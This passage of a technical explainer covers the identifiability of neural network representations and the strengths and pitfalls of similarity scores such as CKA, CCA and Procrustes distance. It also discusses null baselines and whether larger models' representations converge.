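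The matrix $A$ doesn't depend on $x$, so the same invertible linear map connects the two representations for every input. As the previous section showed, inserting any invertible matrix before a linear output layer leaves the outputs unchanged if the output weights undo it. Roeder and colleagues prove the converse, that if two models give equal probabilities, their representations in this layer can differ only by such a matrix.

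The argument needs $L$ and $L'$ to be invertible, which is the diversity condition. Suppose the last layer has two units holding $a$ and $b$, as in Network A, and the only outputs are "question" and "statement", so there is one difference vector. If that vector is $(2,0)$, the probabilities determine $2a$ but do not constrain the second unit, which could hold $b$ in one network and something unrelated in another. A third output with a difference vector of $(1,1)$ would also determine $a+b$, which is enough to recover both $a$ and $b$. In general, a classifier needs at least one more class than it has units in its last layer. GPT-2 has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 coordinates. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 units in its last layer, so it fails the condition on a dataset with ten classes.

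Roeder and colleagues tested how close real training comes to this ideal by training pairs of models and measuring the mean canonical correlation between their representations. This score is the average correlation between pairs of directions, one in each representation, chosen so that their values correlate as strongly as possible. It equals 1 when the representations are linearly related. For models that learned to match the top and bottom patches of an image, the score rose with more training, more data and more hidden units. They also compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers. This comparison is only a loose test of the theorem, since the four models have different widths and don't give the same probabilities.

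### Nearly equal probabilities are not enough

The theorem is useful in practice only if models with nearly equal probabilities also have nearly linearly related representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that this can fail in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They measured the difference between models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p'(y\mid x)$ over outputs drawn from the first model. This is a natural choice because the usual training loss is a KL divergence from the data plus a constant.

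A small case shows the idea. Two image classifiers with four classes and two-dimensional representations place their images at these points:

| | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(-1,0)$ | $(0,-1)$ |
| Second model | $(1,0)$ | $(-1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,-1)$ |

The output vector for each class points towards that class's images and has length $\rho$. When $\rho=10$, both models give the correct class a probability of 0.9999 for every image, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. But no linear map takes the first row to the second. A linear map that keeps the cats at $(1,0)$ must also fix $(-1,0)$, where the first model has its cars and the second has its dogs.

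The KL divergence stays small despite this because the models disagree only about unlikely outputs. Given a picture of a cat, the first model gives "dog" about 22,000 times the probability of "car", and the second model does the reverse. In both models, these two classes together have a probability of less than 0.01%, so the disagreement adds almost nothing to the divergence, which weights each output by its probability. The proof by Roeder and colleagues, however, uses the log-ratios of all pairs of outputs, including unlikely ones.

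The general construction works the same way. Nielsen and colleagues permute the output vectors among the classes, move each cluster of inputs along with its class, and lengthen the output vectors. In a simulation, lengthening them from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. They also proved that if each input has one correct label, two models can come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related.

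Something similar can happen in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 several times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with only two coordinates in the last layer. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This pair shows that clusters can swap places, but the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly identical. Two coordinates also force the ten classes into some order around a circle, and a wider layer would leave more room.

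To restore the link, Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based directly on log-probabilities. For each output, it rescales both models' log-probabilities to a comparable spread, subtracts one from the other and measures how much the difference varies between inputs. It then does the same with inputs and outputs exchanged, and takes the largest value. Two further terms with a tiny weight make it a proper metric. Unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones, so the distance stayed at about 1.32 in the simulation while the KL divergence fell towards zero. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match up to the allowed linear maps and 1 means no relation.

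This guarantee is weak in practice. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, so $\epsilon$ must be below 0.25 for two coordinates and below about 0.0007 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. But the two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart. The experiments suggest that a looser relationship holds more widely. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, with twenty seeds for each width from 16 to 256 units. Wider networks were closer together under the new distance and had more similar representations, which fits the earlier finding that linear similarity increases with model size.

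The choice of distance also matters for distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a student trained with the KL divergence can match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. In experiments on synthetic and image data, students trained to match differences between the teacher's scores preserved more of these concepts. An auditor therefore can't assume that a linear probe will find the same concepts in the student just because the two models give similar answers.

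### Reaching the intermediate layers

These results concern the last layer, but interpretability researchers mostly study earlier ones. Nelson and colleagues, whose definition of identifiability includes a tolerance $\epsilon$ for small mismatches between runs, extend the argument to earlier layers by cutting each network in two. Let $f$ compute the activations at the layer of interest and let $g$ compute everything after it. If two runs produce the same outputs, then $g(f(x))=g'(f'(x))$. If $g'$ never sends two different activations to the same output, we can also run it backwards:

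$$f'(x)=T(f(x)),\qquad T=g'^{-1}\circ g.$$

$T$ translates one run's activations into the other's, and so far it could bend space in any way. Now suppose that $g$ and $g'$ stretch or shrink distances between nearby points by a factor of at most $1+L$. Then $T$ changes distances by a factor of at most $(1+L)^2$. By a theorem from geometry, a map that nearly preserves distances lies close to a rigid motion, meaning a rotation or reflection with a possible shift. The two representations therefore match up to a rigid motion, with a tolerance of

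$$\epsilon=c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any two activations and $c_D$ depends only on the number of dimensions.

The constant is large, about 18.8 in three dimensions, and it does not shrink in higher dimensions. The theorem rules out very little unless the tolerance $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\Delta$, the size of the whole cloud of points. In three dimensions, this requires $L$ to be below about 0.0014, so the later layers may change distances by at most 0.14%. The theorem also requires the later layers to discard no information, whereas a classifier's later layers normally discard a lot.

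For language models, Nelson and colleagues treat the last layer's representation as the output of $g$, but Roeder and colleagues' theorem determines that representation only up to a linear map. If this map stretches some directions more than others, $T$ may too. The argument therefore leads to a near-rigid relation only if the last layers of the two runs are already related by something close to a rotation.

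Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction about distances on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They trained pairs on images of handwritten digits, using an architecture in which one setting controls how much the decoder can distort distances. As the distortion decreased, the error after the best rigid alignment fell towards zero, even though the reconstructions were far from perfect. They also aligned pairs of existing models and reported the average error as a fraction of the largest distance between activations:

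| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips | Rigid alignment | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |
| Masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden parts of images | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |

Rotations account for much of the difference in every pair. Nelson and colleagues' description of the linear match for Pythia as "excellent" seems generous. In theory, a linear map should align Pythia's last layer exactly, yet it removes only about 40% of the error that remains after reordering and sign flips. An error of 0.131 is also hard to judge without the error for an unrelated pair. The researchers fitted and scored the alignments on the same data. For Pythia and ResNet-18, they used the layer just before the output, so this experiment does not test the claim about the middle layers of language models.

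### Why rotation is the hard part

The covariance of the activations can narrow an unknown linear map to a rotation. Whitening shifts and rescales a set of activations so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. If one network's activations are $A$ times another's, with covariance matrices $\Sigma'=A\Sigma A^\top$ and $\Sigma$, their whitened versions differ by

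$$U=\Sigma'^{-1/2}A\,\Sigma^{1/2},$$

and multiplying out gives $UU^\top=I$, so $U$ is orthogonal. In the running example, whitening undoes the shear in Network C, whose units hold $(a,a+b)$, and leaves a square of four points again.

Whitening cannot recover the original axes, because the covariance matrix of whitened data is the identity and remains so after any rotation. The activations of networks A and B already have this covariance matrix, although the two networks' units differ by 45 degrees.

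Other properties of the distribution, such as independence, may distinguish them. A's units, $a$ and $b$, are independent. B's units, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$, are uncorrelated but not independent. Each is zero for half of the inputs, so if they were independent, both would be zero for a quarter of the inputs. But they are never zero together, because $a$ and $b$ are either equal or opposite.

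Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of difference. It assumes that the data are linear mixtures of sources that vary independently, like several voices picked up by several microphones, and it tries to recover the sources. A mixture of independent sources tends to look more Gaussian than the sources do. A common method is therefore to whiten the data and then look for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian, is one way to measure this. For a direction at angle $\theta$ from Network A's first axis, the kurtosis is

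$$\mathbb E\left[(a\cos\theta+b\sin\theta)^4\right]=1+\sin^2 2\theta.$$

The kurtosis is 2 for both of B's units. It falls to 1 along $a$ and $b$, where it is furthest from the Gaussian value of 3. ICA would therefore rotate B's axes by 45 degrees and recover the two properties, but it cannot determine their order or signs.

If $a$ and $b$ were independent Gaussians, the kurtosis would be 3 at every angle. The density of a whitened Gaussian cloud depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating the cloud doesn't change its distribution, and no statistic of the activations can identify the original axes. Nelson and colleagues quote Pierre Comon's 1994 theorem that ICA determines the sources up to order, sign and scale if they are independent, there is no noise and at most one of them is Gaussian. One Gaussian source is allowed because once ICA has found all the others, only one direction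 is left for it.

Independence is a strong assumption about real data. The components that ICA finds after whitening are uncorrelated by construction. If the questions in a dataset are more often polite than the statements, $a$ and $b$ are correlated, so ICA cannot return both exactly. ICA may still be useful for comparing networks, because two runs can give the same components even if these are not the true factors behind the data. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two runs match up to a linear map within a small tolerance, their ICA components match up to order and sign within a somewhat different tolerance, provided ICA has a clear best solution for each run.

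On the models in the table, ICA reduced the error from 0.219 to 0.202 for Pythia and from 0.382 to 0.312 for ResNet-18. These reductions are 25% and 40% of those from a rotation fitted to both networks at once. For the masked autoencoders, the share was 59%. ICA processes each network separately, so the gains don't come from fitting the networks to each other, but most of the ambiguity in the language model remains.

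ICA's record in recovering known factors is also mixed. Nelson and colleagues applied it to autoencoders trained on images generated from known factors, such as an object's shape and colour, and measured how far each coordinate depends on only one factor. On simple rendered shapes, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.79. On photographs of a real robot arm, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. In a large model of microscope images, ICA helped a classifier detect, in batches it had not seen, whether a gene had been altered. For one gene, the AUROC was 0.724 with whitening alone, 0.725 after a random rotation and 0.749 after the ICA rotation. The random rotation made almost no difference, which suggests that the gain came from ICA's particular choice of axes.

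### Using the observations to choose the axes

Some training methods remove the information that ICA needs. LeJEPA, which trains a model to predict one observation's representation from another's, pushes the activations towards a whitened Gaussian distribution. If the factors behind the observations are independent Gaussians that change over time in a simple way, the best LeJEPA solution recovers them up to a rotation.

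Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, look for the missing information in how the observations depend on the factors. The footprint of a factor is the set of observed variables that it affects, such as the pixels that change when an object moves. Suppose there are two factors and two pixels, and each factor affects only its own pixel. There are two dependencies in total. If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, both new coordinates affect both pixels, and there are four. DSReg therefore chooses the rotation with the fewest dependencies. (Sparse autoencoders also rely on sparsity to choose directions, but in the coefficients for each input.)

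Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every factor up to order and sign under two conditions. The first is that no two factors have the same footprint, though one footprint may contain another. For example, lighting may affect every pixel while an object affects only a few. The second is that no rotation cancels a real dependency for every input. This condition fails if a pixel is a fixed weighted sum of two factors, because rotating the axes so that one aligns with that sum removes the pixel's dependence on the other.

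In practice, the true dependencies are unknown, so DSReg estimates them. It whitens the activations, selects points and uses regression on each point's nearest neighbours to estimate how the observations change with each coordinate. It then looks for the rotation that minimises the average sum of the absolute values of these estimates, which is easier to optimise than a count of non-zero entries.

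In synthetic tests with nested footprints, DSReg recovered the factors almost perfectly for every number of factors tested, while ICA and two other methods that use only the activations left them mixed. When Zheng and colleagues gave two factors identical footprints, DSReg could not separate them but still found the plane they span, as the theory predicts. For encoders trained on images, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the true factor values. All of these benchmarks were simulated or rendered, and the guarantee holds only if training has already reduced the ambiguity to a linear one. It is also unclear what would replace pixels in a language model, since text consists of discrete tokens and lacks the derivatives that DSReg estimates.

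### When a high score does not mean recovery

Experiments like these need a score for how well a representation recovers known factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the common scores on representations they built by hand from known factors. They knew exactly what each representation contained, so they could attribute a wrong result to the score rather than to poor training.

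The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the absolute correlations over the best pairing. It is meant to be high only if each coordinate holds one factor, but correlation between factors can also raise it. Suppose a network's two units hold $2a+b$ and $a+2b$. The MCC is 0.89 if $a$ and $b$ are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the units mix them in the same proportions in both cases. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a linearly mixed representation approaches 1 as the factors become more strongly correlated.

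The MCC can also stay high when a representation loses information. It excludes unpaired factors, so it remained at 1 when a representation kept only one of ten factors. It can be too low as well. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several coordinates, for example by storing its sine and cosine, the MCC fell even though the factors were fully recoverable.

An alternative is $R^2$, the share of the factors' variance that a linear readout from all the coordinates can predict. It was much less affected by correlated factors and usually fell when information was missing. However, $R^2$ is the same for Networks A and B, so it can be used to test whether the factors were recovered up to a linear map, but not to support a claim about individual units.

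Small samples can inflate the MCC. With many coordinates to choose from, some will correlate with a factor by chance, and the pairing selects those. In one test with half as many coordinates as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider the score unreliable once there is more than about one coordinate for every ten samples. A language model layer with 4,096 units would need over 40,000 labelled examples to stay within that limit, but studies often use a few hundred. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random representation of the same size as a null baseline.

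Zheng and colleagues use the MCC to evaluate DSReg, but they apply it to the same representation before and after the rotation. Chance correlations would raise both scores, so these correlations are unlikely to explain the improvement.

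## What do CKA and related scores measure, and what do they ignore?

Researchers seldom know which factors a real network should have recovered, so they usually compare networks with each other. The common scores reduce two representation matrices to one number, and each score is unchanged by its own set of transformations.

### CKA from two tables of similarities

Two layers may have different numbers of units, so we can't simply subtract one representation matrix from the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing inputs with inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the representation matrices of two networks on the same $n$ inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. The Gram matrices

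$$K=XX^\top,\qquad L=YY^\top$$

both have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whatever the widths of the layers. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the first network's activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, so it is large when the network represents the two inputs similarly. Linear CKA treats both matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F},$$

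where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1.

If we rotate the first network's activations by an orthogonal matrix $R$, the Gram matrix $K=XX^\top$ becomes $(XR)(XR)^\top=XRR^\top X^\top=XX^\top$, so the score stays the same. Multiplying all activations by a nonzero constant $c$ multiplies $K$ by $c^2$, which cancels between the score's numerator and denominator. A general invertible matrix $A$ gives $XAA^\top X^\top$, where $AA^\top$ does not cancel, so the score can change.

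In the running example, Networks A and B, which differ by a 45-degree rotation, both have the Gram matrix

$$K=L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

so their CKA is exactly 1, although no unit of A matches a unit of B. Kornblith and colleagues give an identity that explains why. The numerator of CKA equals $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. If we compare A with itself, two of the four correlations are 1 and two are 0, so their squares add up to 2. If we compare A with B, all four have size 0.71, and their squares again add up to 2. CKA depends only on the total, which can come from a few perfect matches or from many partial ones.

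A high CKA can therefore support the claim that two networks have the same geometry, but not the claim that they share an individual feature. A lower score does not show that information is missing. For example, network C, whose units hold $(a,a+b)$, has a CKA of 0.80 with A, although a linear probe can recover both properties from either network.

### Scores with other invariances

The mean canonical correlation in the previous section comes from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the most strongly correlated pair of directions, one from each representation, then the most strongly correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. To compute all the correlations at once, we whiten each representation, $Q_X=X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}$, and take the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$. An invertible linear map of $X$ only rotates $Q_X$, so it leaves these correlations unchanged.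 If the layers are equally wide, the mean squared correlation equals the CKA of the whitened activations.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) drops the principal components with the least variance, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the total, and then applies CCA. This makes the result less sensitive to noise. It also weakens CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps, because a map that stretches a small component can lift it above the cut-off.

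Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists of distances. With Euclidean distances, it is closely related to CKA. If $D$ holds the squared distances, $K$ holds the inner products, and $H$ is the matrix that subtracts means, then $HDH=-2HKH$, so the distances determine CKA. Many RSA studies instead use one minus the correlation between two activation vectors as the distance. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that rotating the activations can change the scores from these versions.

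Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. For two layers of equal width, we need the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimises

$$\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XQ).$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$. The singular value decomposition $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$ turns its trace into $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,U^\top QV)$. The matrix $U^\top QV$ is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when they all equal 1. This gives

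$$Q=UV^\top,\qquad \min_Q\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues credits the general solution to Peter Schönemann, who published it in 1966. For A and B, the method recovers the 45-degree rotation and leaves a distance of 0. Unlike the other scores it also produces a map, which researchers can use to carry probes or sparse autoencoders between models. If $Q$ may only reorder units, the distance respects individual units too.

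The table shows these scores for the running example. SVCCA keeps both components here, and the Procrustes distances are for matrices rescaled to norm 1.

| Score | Formula for centred $X$ and $Y$ | Unchanged by | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | mean singular value of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$ | invertible linear maps | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | CCA on the largest principal components | invertible linear maps that keep the same components | 1 | 1 |
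| Linear CKA | $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2\,/\,(\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F)$ | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.80 |
| RSA | correlation of the Euclidean distances | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.44 |
| Procrustes distance | $\sqrt{2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$ | rotation, uniform scaling | 0 | 0.42 |

CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance ignore the same transformations but give quite different values for the shear in Network C, so a value of 0.8 on one scale doesn't correspond to any fixed value on another.

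### More units than inputs

It might seem best to ignore as many transformations as possible, since the next layer can undo any invertible linear map of its inputs. Kornblith and colleagues showed that this fails for wide layers. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ rows and $p\ge n$ columns, and that the rows of each are linearly independent. We can add $p-n$ further rows to each so that both become square and invertible. Call the results $X'$ and $Y'$ and let $A=X'^{-1}Y'$. Then $X'A=Y'$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation are

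$$XA=Y.$$

An invertible linear map therefore takes any such representation to any other. If a score $s$ is unchanged by all these maps, then for every third representation $Z$

$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z).$$

With 1,000 inputs and a layer of 4,096 units, the CCA score would be perfect for any two networks whose centred activations have the largest possible rank, so it could not distinguish between them.

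Kornblith and colleagues also object that such a score gives every direction equal weight, regardless of how much the activations vary along it. Gradient descent learns directions of high variance first, and networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar large principal components. A score that ignores scale can't distinguish two networks that agree only on these large components from two that agree only on small ones.

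"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each trained from a different seed. For each layer of one copy, the test checked whether the most similar layer of another copy was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of CCA or SVCCA. On translation transformers, every score did reasonably well, and CCA sometimes beat linear CKA. That comparison used about 76,000 tokens, far more than the number of units in a layer, so the argument about wide layers did not apply.

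CKA can be useful for identifying a layer's depth, which is a much easier task than identifying its features. Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper and found with CKA that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. Consistent with this, the accuracy of probes trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### How a few directions can dominate CKA

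Let $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $K$, and let $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ be those of $L$. Each eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along one principal component. CKA can then be written as

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

CKA weights each match between components by the product of their variances. Suppose one network's units hold $(3a,b)$ and another's hold $(3a,c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$. The second network contains no information about $b$, yet the CKA is $81/82$, or about 0.99. In each network, the first unit has nine times the variance of the second, so the match between the first units counts 81 times as much as a match between the second units would. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5, because CCA gives the shared and unshared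 directions equal weight.

This matters for interpretability because the features of interest may account for little of the variance. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which removing low-variance components made probes significantly less accurate but hardly changed the CKA score.

A few directions can also make many layers appear nearly identical. When researchers plot the CKA between all pairs of layers in a very wide or deep image classifier, they often see a large block of such layers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) traced this block to a single principal component that is passed from layer to layer. Removing the component made the block almost disappear. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) then found that the component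 reflects a small number of images with unusually large activations, which account for the entire block in the linear CKA plots. These images look alike, but what they have in common depends on the random seed.

Davari and colleagues worked out how far one input can lower the score. Take a representation matrix, copy it, and move a single input further and further away in the copy. In the limit, the copy's Gram matrix describes nothing except the difference between that input and all the others. For an input whose original distance from the centre was typical, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

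$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) measures effective dimension. It equals $d$ if the variance is spread evenly over $d$ directions and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. With 10,000 inputs and a PR of 25, the CKA falls to 0.0005, although 9,999 of the inputs have not moved.

Moving a whole group of inputs has a similar effect, and the network's output stays the same if the move is orthogonal to the next layer's weights. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have a high or low CKA with a target, and in many cases they could change the score greatly with little effect on the networks' behaviour. Someone who relies on CKA should therefore check whether the result holds after removing the first principal component and the inputs with the largest activations.

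RBF CKA reduces the weight of distant points by replacing the inner product with $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. A small $\sigma$ emphasises pairs of inputs that lie close together, but it also makes the score depend more on the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models was stable across random subsets of 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with a narrow kernel varied slightly more even with 30,000.

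### The score of two unrelated networks

A CKA of 0.8 sounds high, but its meaning depends on the null baseline, the score that unrelated representations would get. Suppose the activations of two layers, each with $d$ units, are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. Each diagonal entry of $K$ is a sum of $d$ squares, so it is close to $d$. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ products with random signs, and its square averages $d$. The same holds for $L$. The off-diagonal entries of the two matrices are unrelated, so their products average out to zero, but the diagonals agree because every input is similar to itself in both layers. This gives

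$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

For 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, the baseline is about 0.80, the same as the CKA between Networks A and C. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. Murphy and colleagues quote a more general formula that allows layers of different widths and gives nearly the same value here.

They showed how this could mislead in a comparison of two image classifiers with human brain recordings. For 720 images, they compared each layer's activations with fMRI measurements, then repeated the comparison after shuffling the measurements so that each image was paired with the brain response to another image. CKA increased from layer to layer in both cases, and the correct pairing scored only slightly higher. With recordings from MEG, another method of measuring brain activity, correct and shuffled pairings scored the same. Without the shuffled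 control, readers might have mistaken the rise across layers for a finding about vision.

Debiased CKA removes most of this problem. Its estimator excludes the diagonals of the Gram matrices, so it averages zero for unrelated representations, and individual values can be negative. In the same experiment, debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for the correctly paired fMRI data, but it showed no similarity for MEG.

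Real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, so width alone may greatly overstate the baseline. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all shuffles of one network's inputs:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}.$$

For isotropic Gaussian data with $n=1{,}000$ and $d=4{,}096$, the participation ratio is about 804, and the formula gives 0.80 again. Two layers with 4,096 units but an effective dimension of 30 would have a baseline of 0.03. For Networks A and C, compared on only four inputs, the baseline is 0.53, so their score of 0.80 is weaker evidence than it seems. Debiased CKA averages zero under shuffling whatever the effective dimension, and with 1,024 inputs its standard deviation is about 0.0014.

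### Do larger networks converge?

Null baselines have become central to a dispute about whether networks grow more alike as they improve. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys many studies that found similar representations in models with different architectures, training objectives and kinds of data. The best-known version of the idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that increasingly capable models, including image models and text models, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

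Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger models could score higher without being more alike. Wider layers raise the null baseline when the number of inputs stays fixed. Deeper models also have more chances of a high score, because studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 layer pairs, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, the highest CKA rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128.

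Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model many times and recompute the score each time. Let $\tau$ be the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated value is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

After calibration, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.21. When a study reports the maximum over layers, it must apply the same reordering to every layer in each shuffle and then recompute the maximum. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and taking the maximum afterwards still gave inflated scores in the simulation.

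Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same $n = 1{,}024$ captioned images as Huh and colleagues. They used both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, the mutual nearest neighbours score is the share of its $k$ closest other inputs that the two models have in common. Its null baseline is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for $k=10$, regardless of width.

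Before calibration, all the scores increased with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced the correlation with capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but left it near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. RBF CKA with a narrow kernel, which depends on the distances between nearby points, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that global convergence largely disappears after calibration. They instead proposed an Aristotelian hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are.

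A correlation of 0.45 is not zero, and failing to find convergence above a threshold doesn't show that there is none. Gröger and colleagues say that they report whether there is evidence of convergence and do not prove or disprove it. Their positive finding, that networks share neighbourhoods, also concerns only how inputs are arranged. Rotating a representation leaves each input's neighbours unchanged, so shared neighbourhoods are no better evidence of a shared individual feature than a high CKA is.

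### Is calibration itself the cause?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues disputed the explanation for the lost CKA trend. Their formula for the baseline uses effective dimension instead of width, and effective dimension can differ greatly between layers of the same width. The threshold for a maximum over layers should therefore be close to the largest baseline of any pair of layers, even if a different pair produced the highest observed score.

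This could reverse a trend. Suppose a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has a maximum of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the small model now scores higher. If the large model's threshold comes from a layer that was not involved in its best match, the reversal is weak evidence about whether that match was genuine.

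Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models against 17 vision models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its score:

| Language models | Trend of the highest CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

As Shi and colleagues expected, the threshold followed the largest baseline in all four model families. Calibration removed or reversed the CKA trend in the three families where this baseline grew at least as fast as CKA. In Pythia, CKA grew faster, by 0.024 per doubling of model size compared with 0.006 for the threshold, and the trend remained. Calibration changed the trends of mutual nearest neighbours and debiased CKA by at most 0.06. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only final layers, calibrated CKA kept the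 sign of its trend in every family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their results weaken the argument that a lost trend means the models do not converge, but they do not rule out width as a cause. Size, depth and width increase together in these model families, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and a wider layer may well have a higher effective dimension. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. If taking the maximum before calibrating were the whole problem, calibrating each pair of layers first should have preserved the LLaMA-1 trend. The researchers expected this, but the result was −0.88.

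The fixed-depth trends are also fragile. Like Huh and colleagues, Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations before rescaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at middle depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours. So the local result depends on preprocessing, even though it is robust to calibration. The cause may be the extreme coordinates that Adam produces in the residual stream, since a few of them can dominate every distance.

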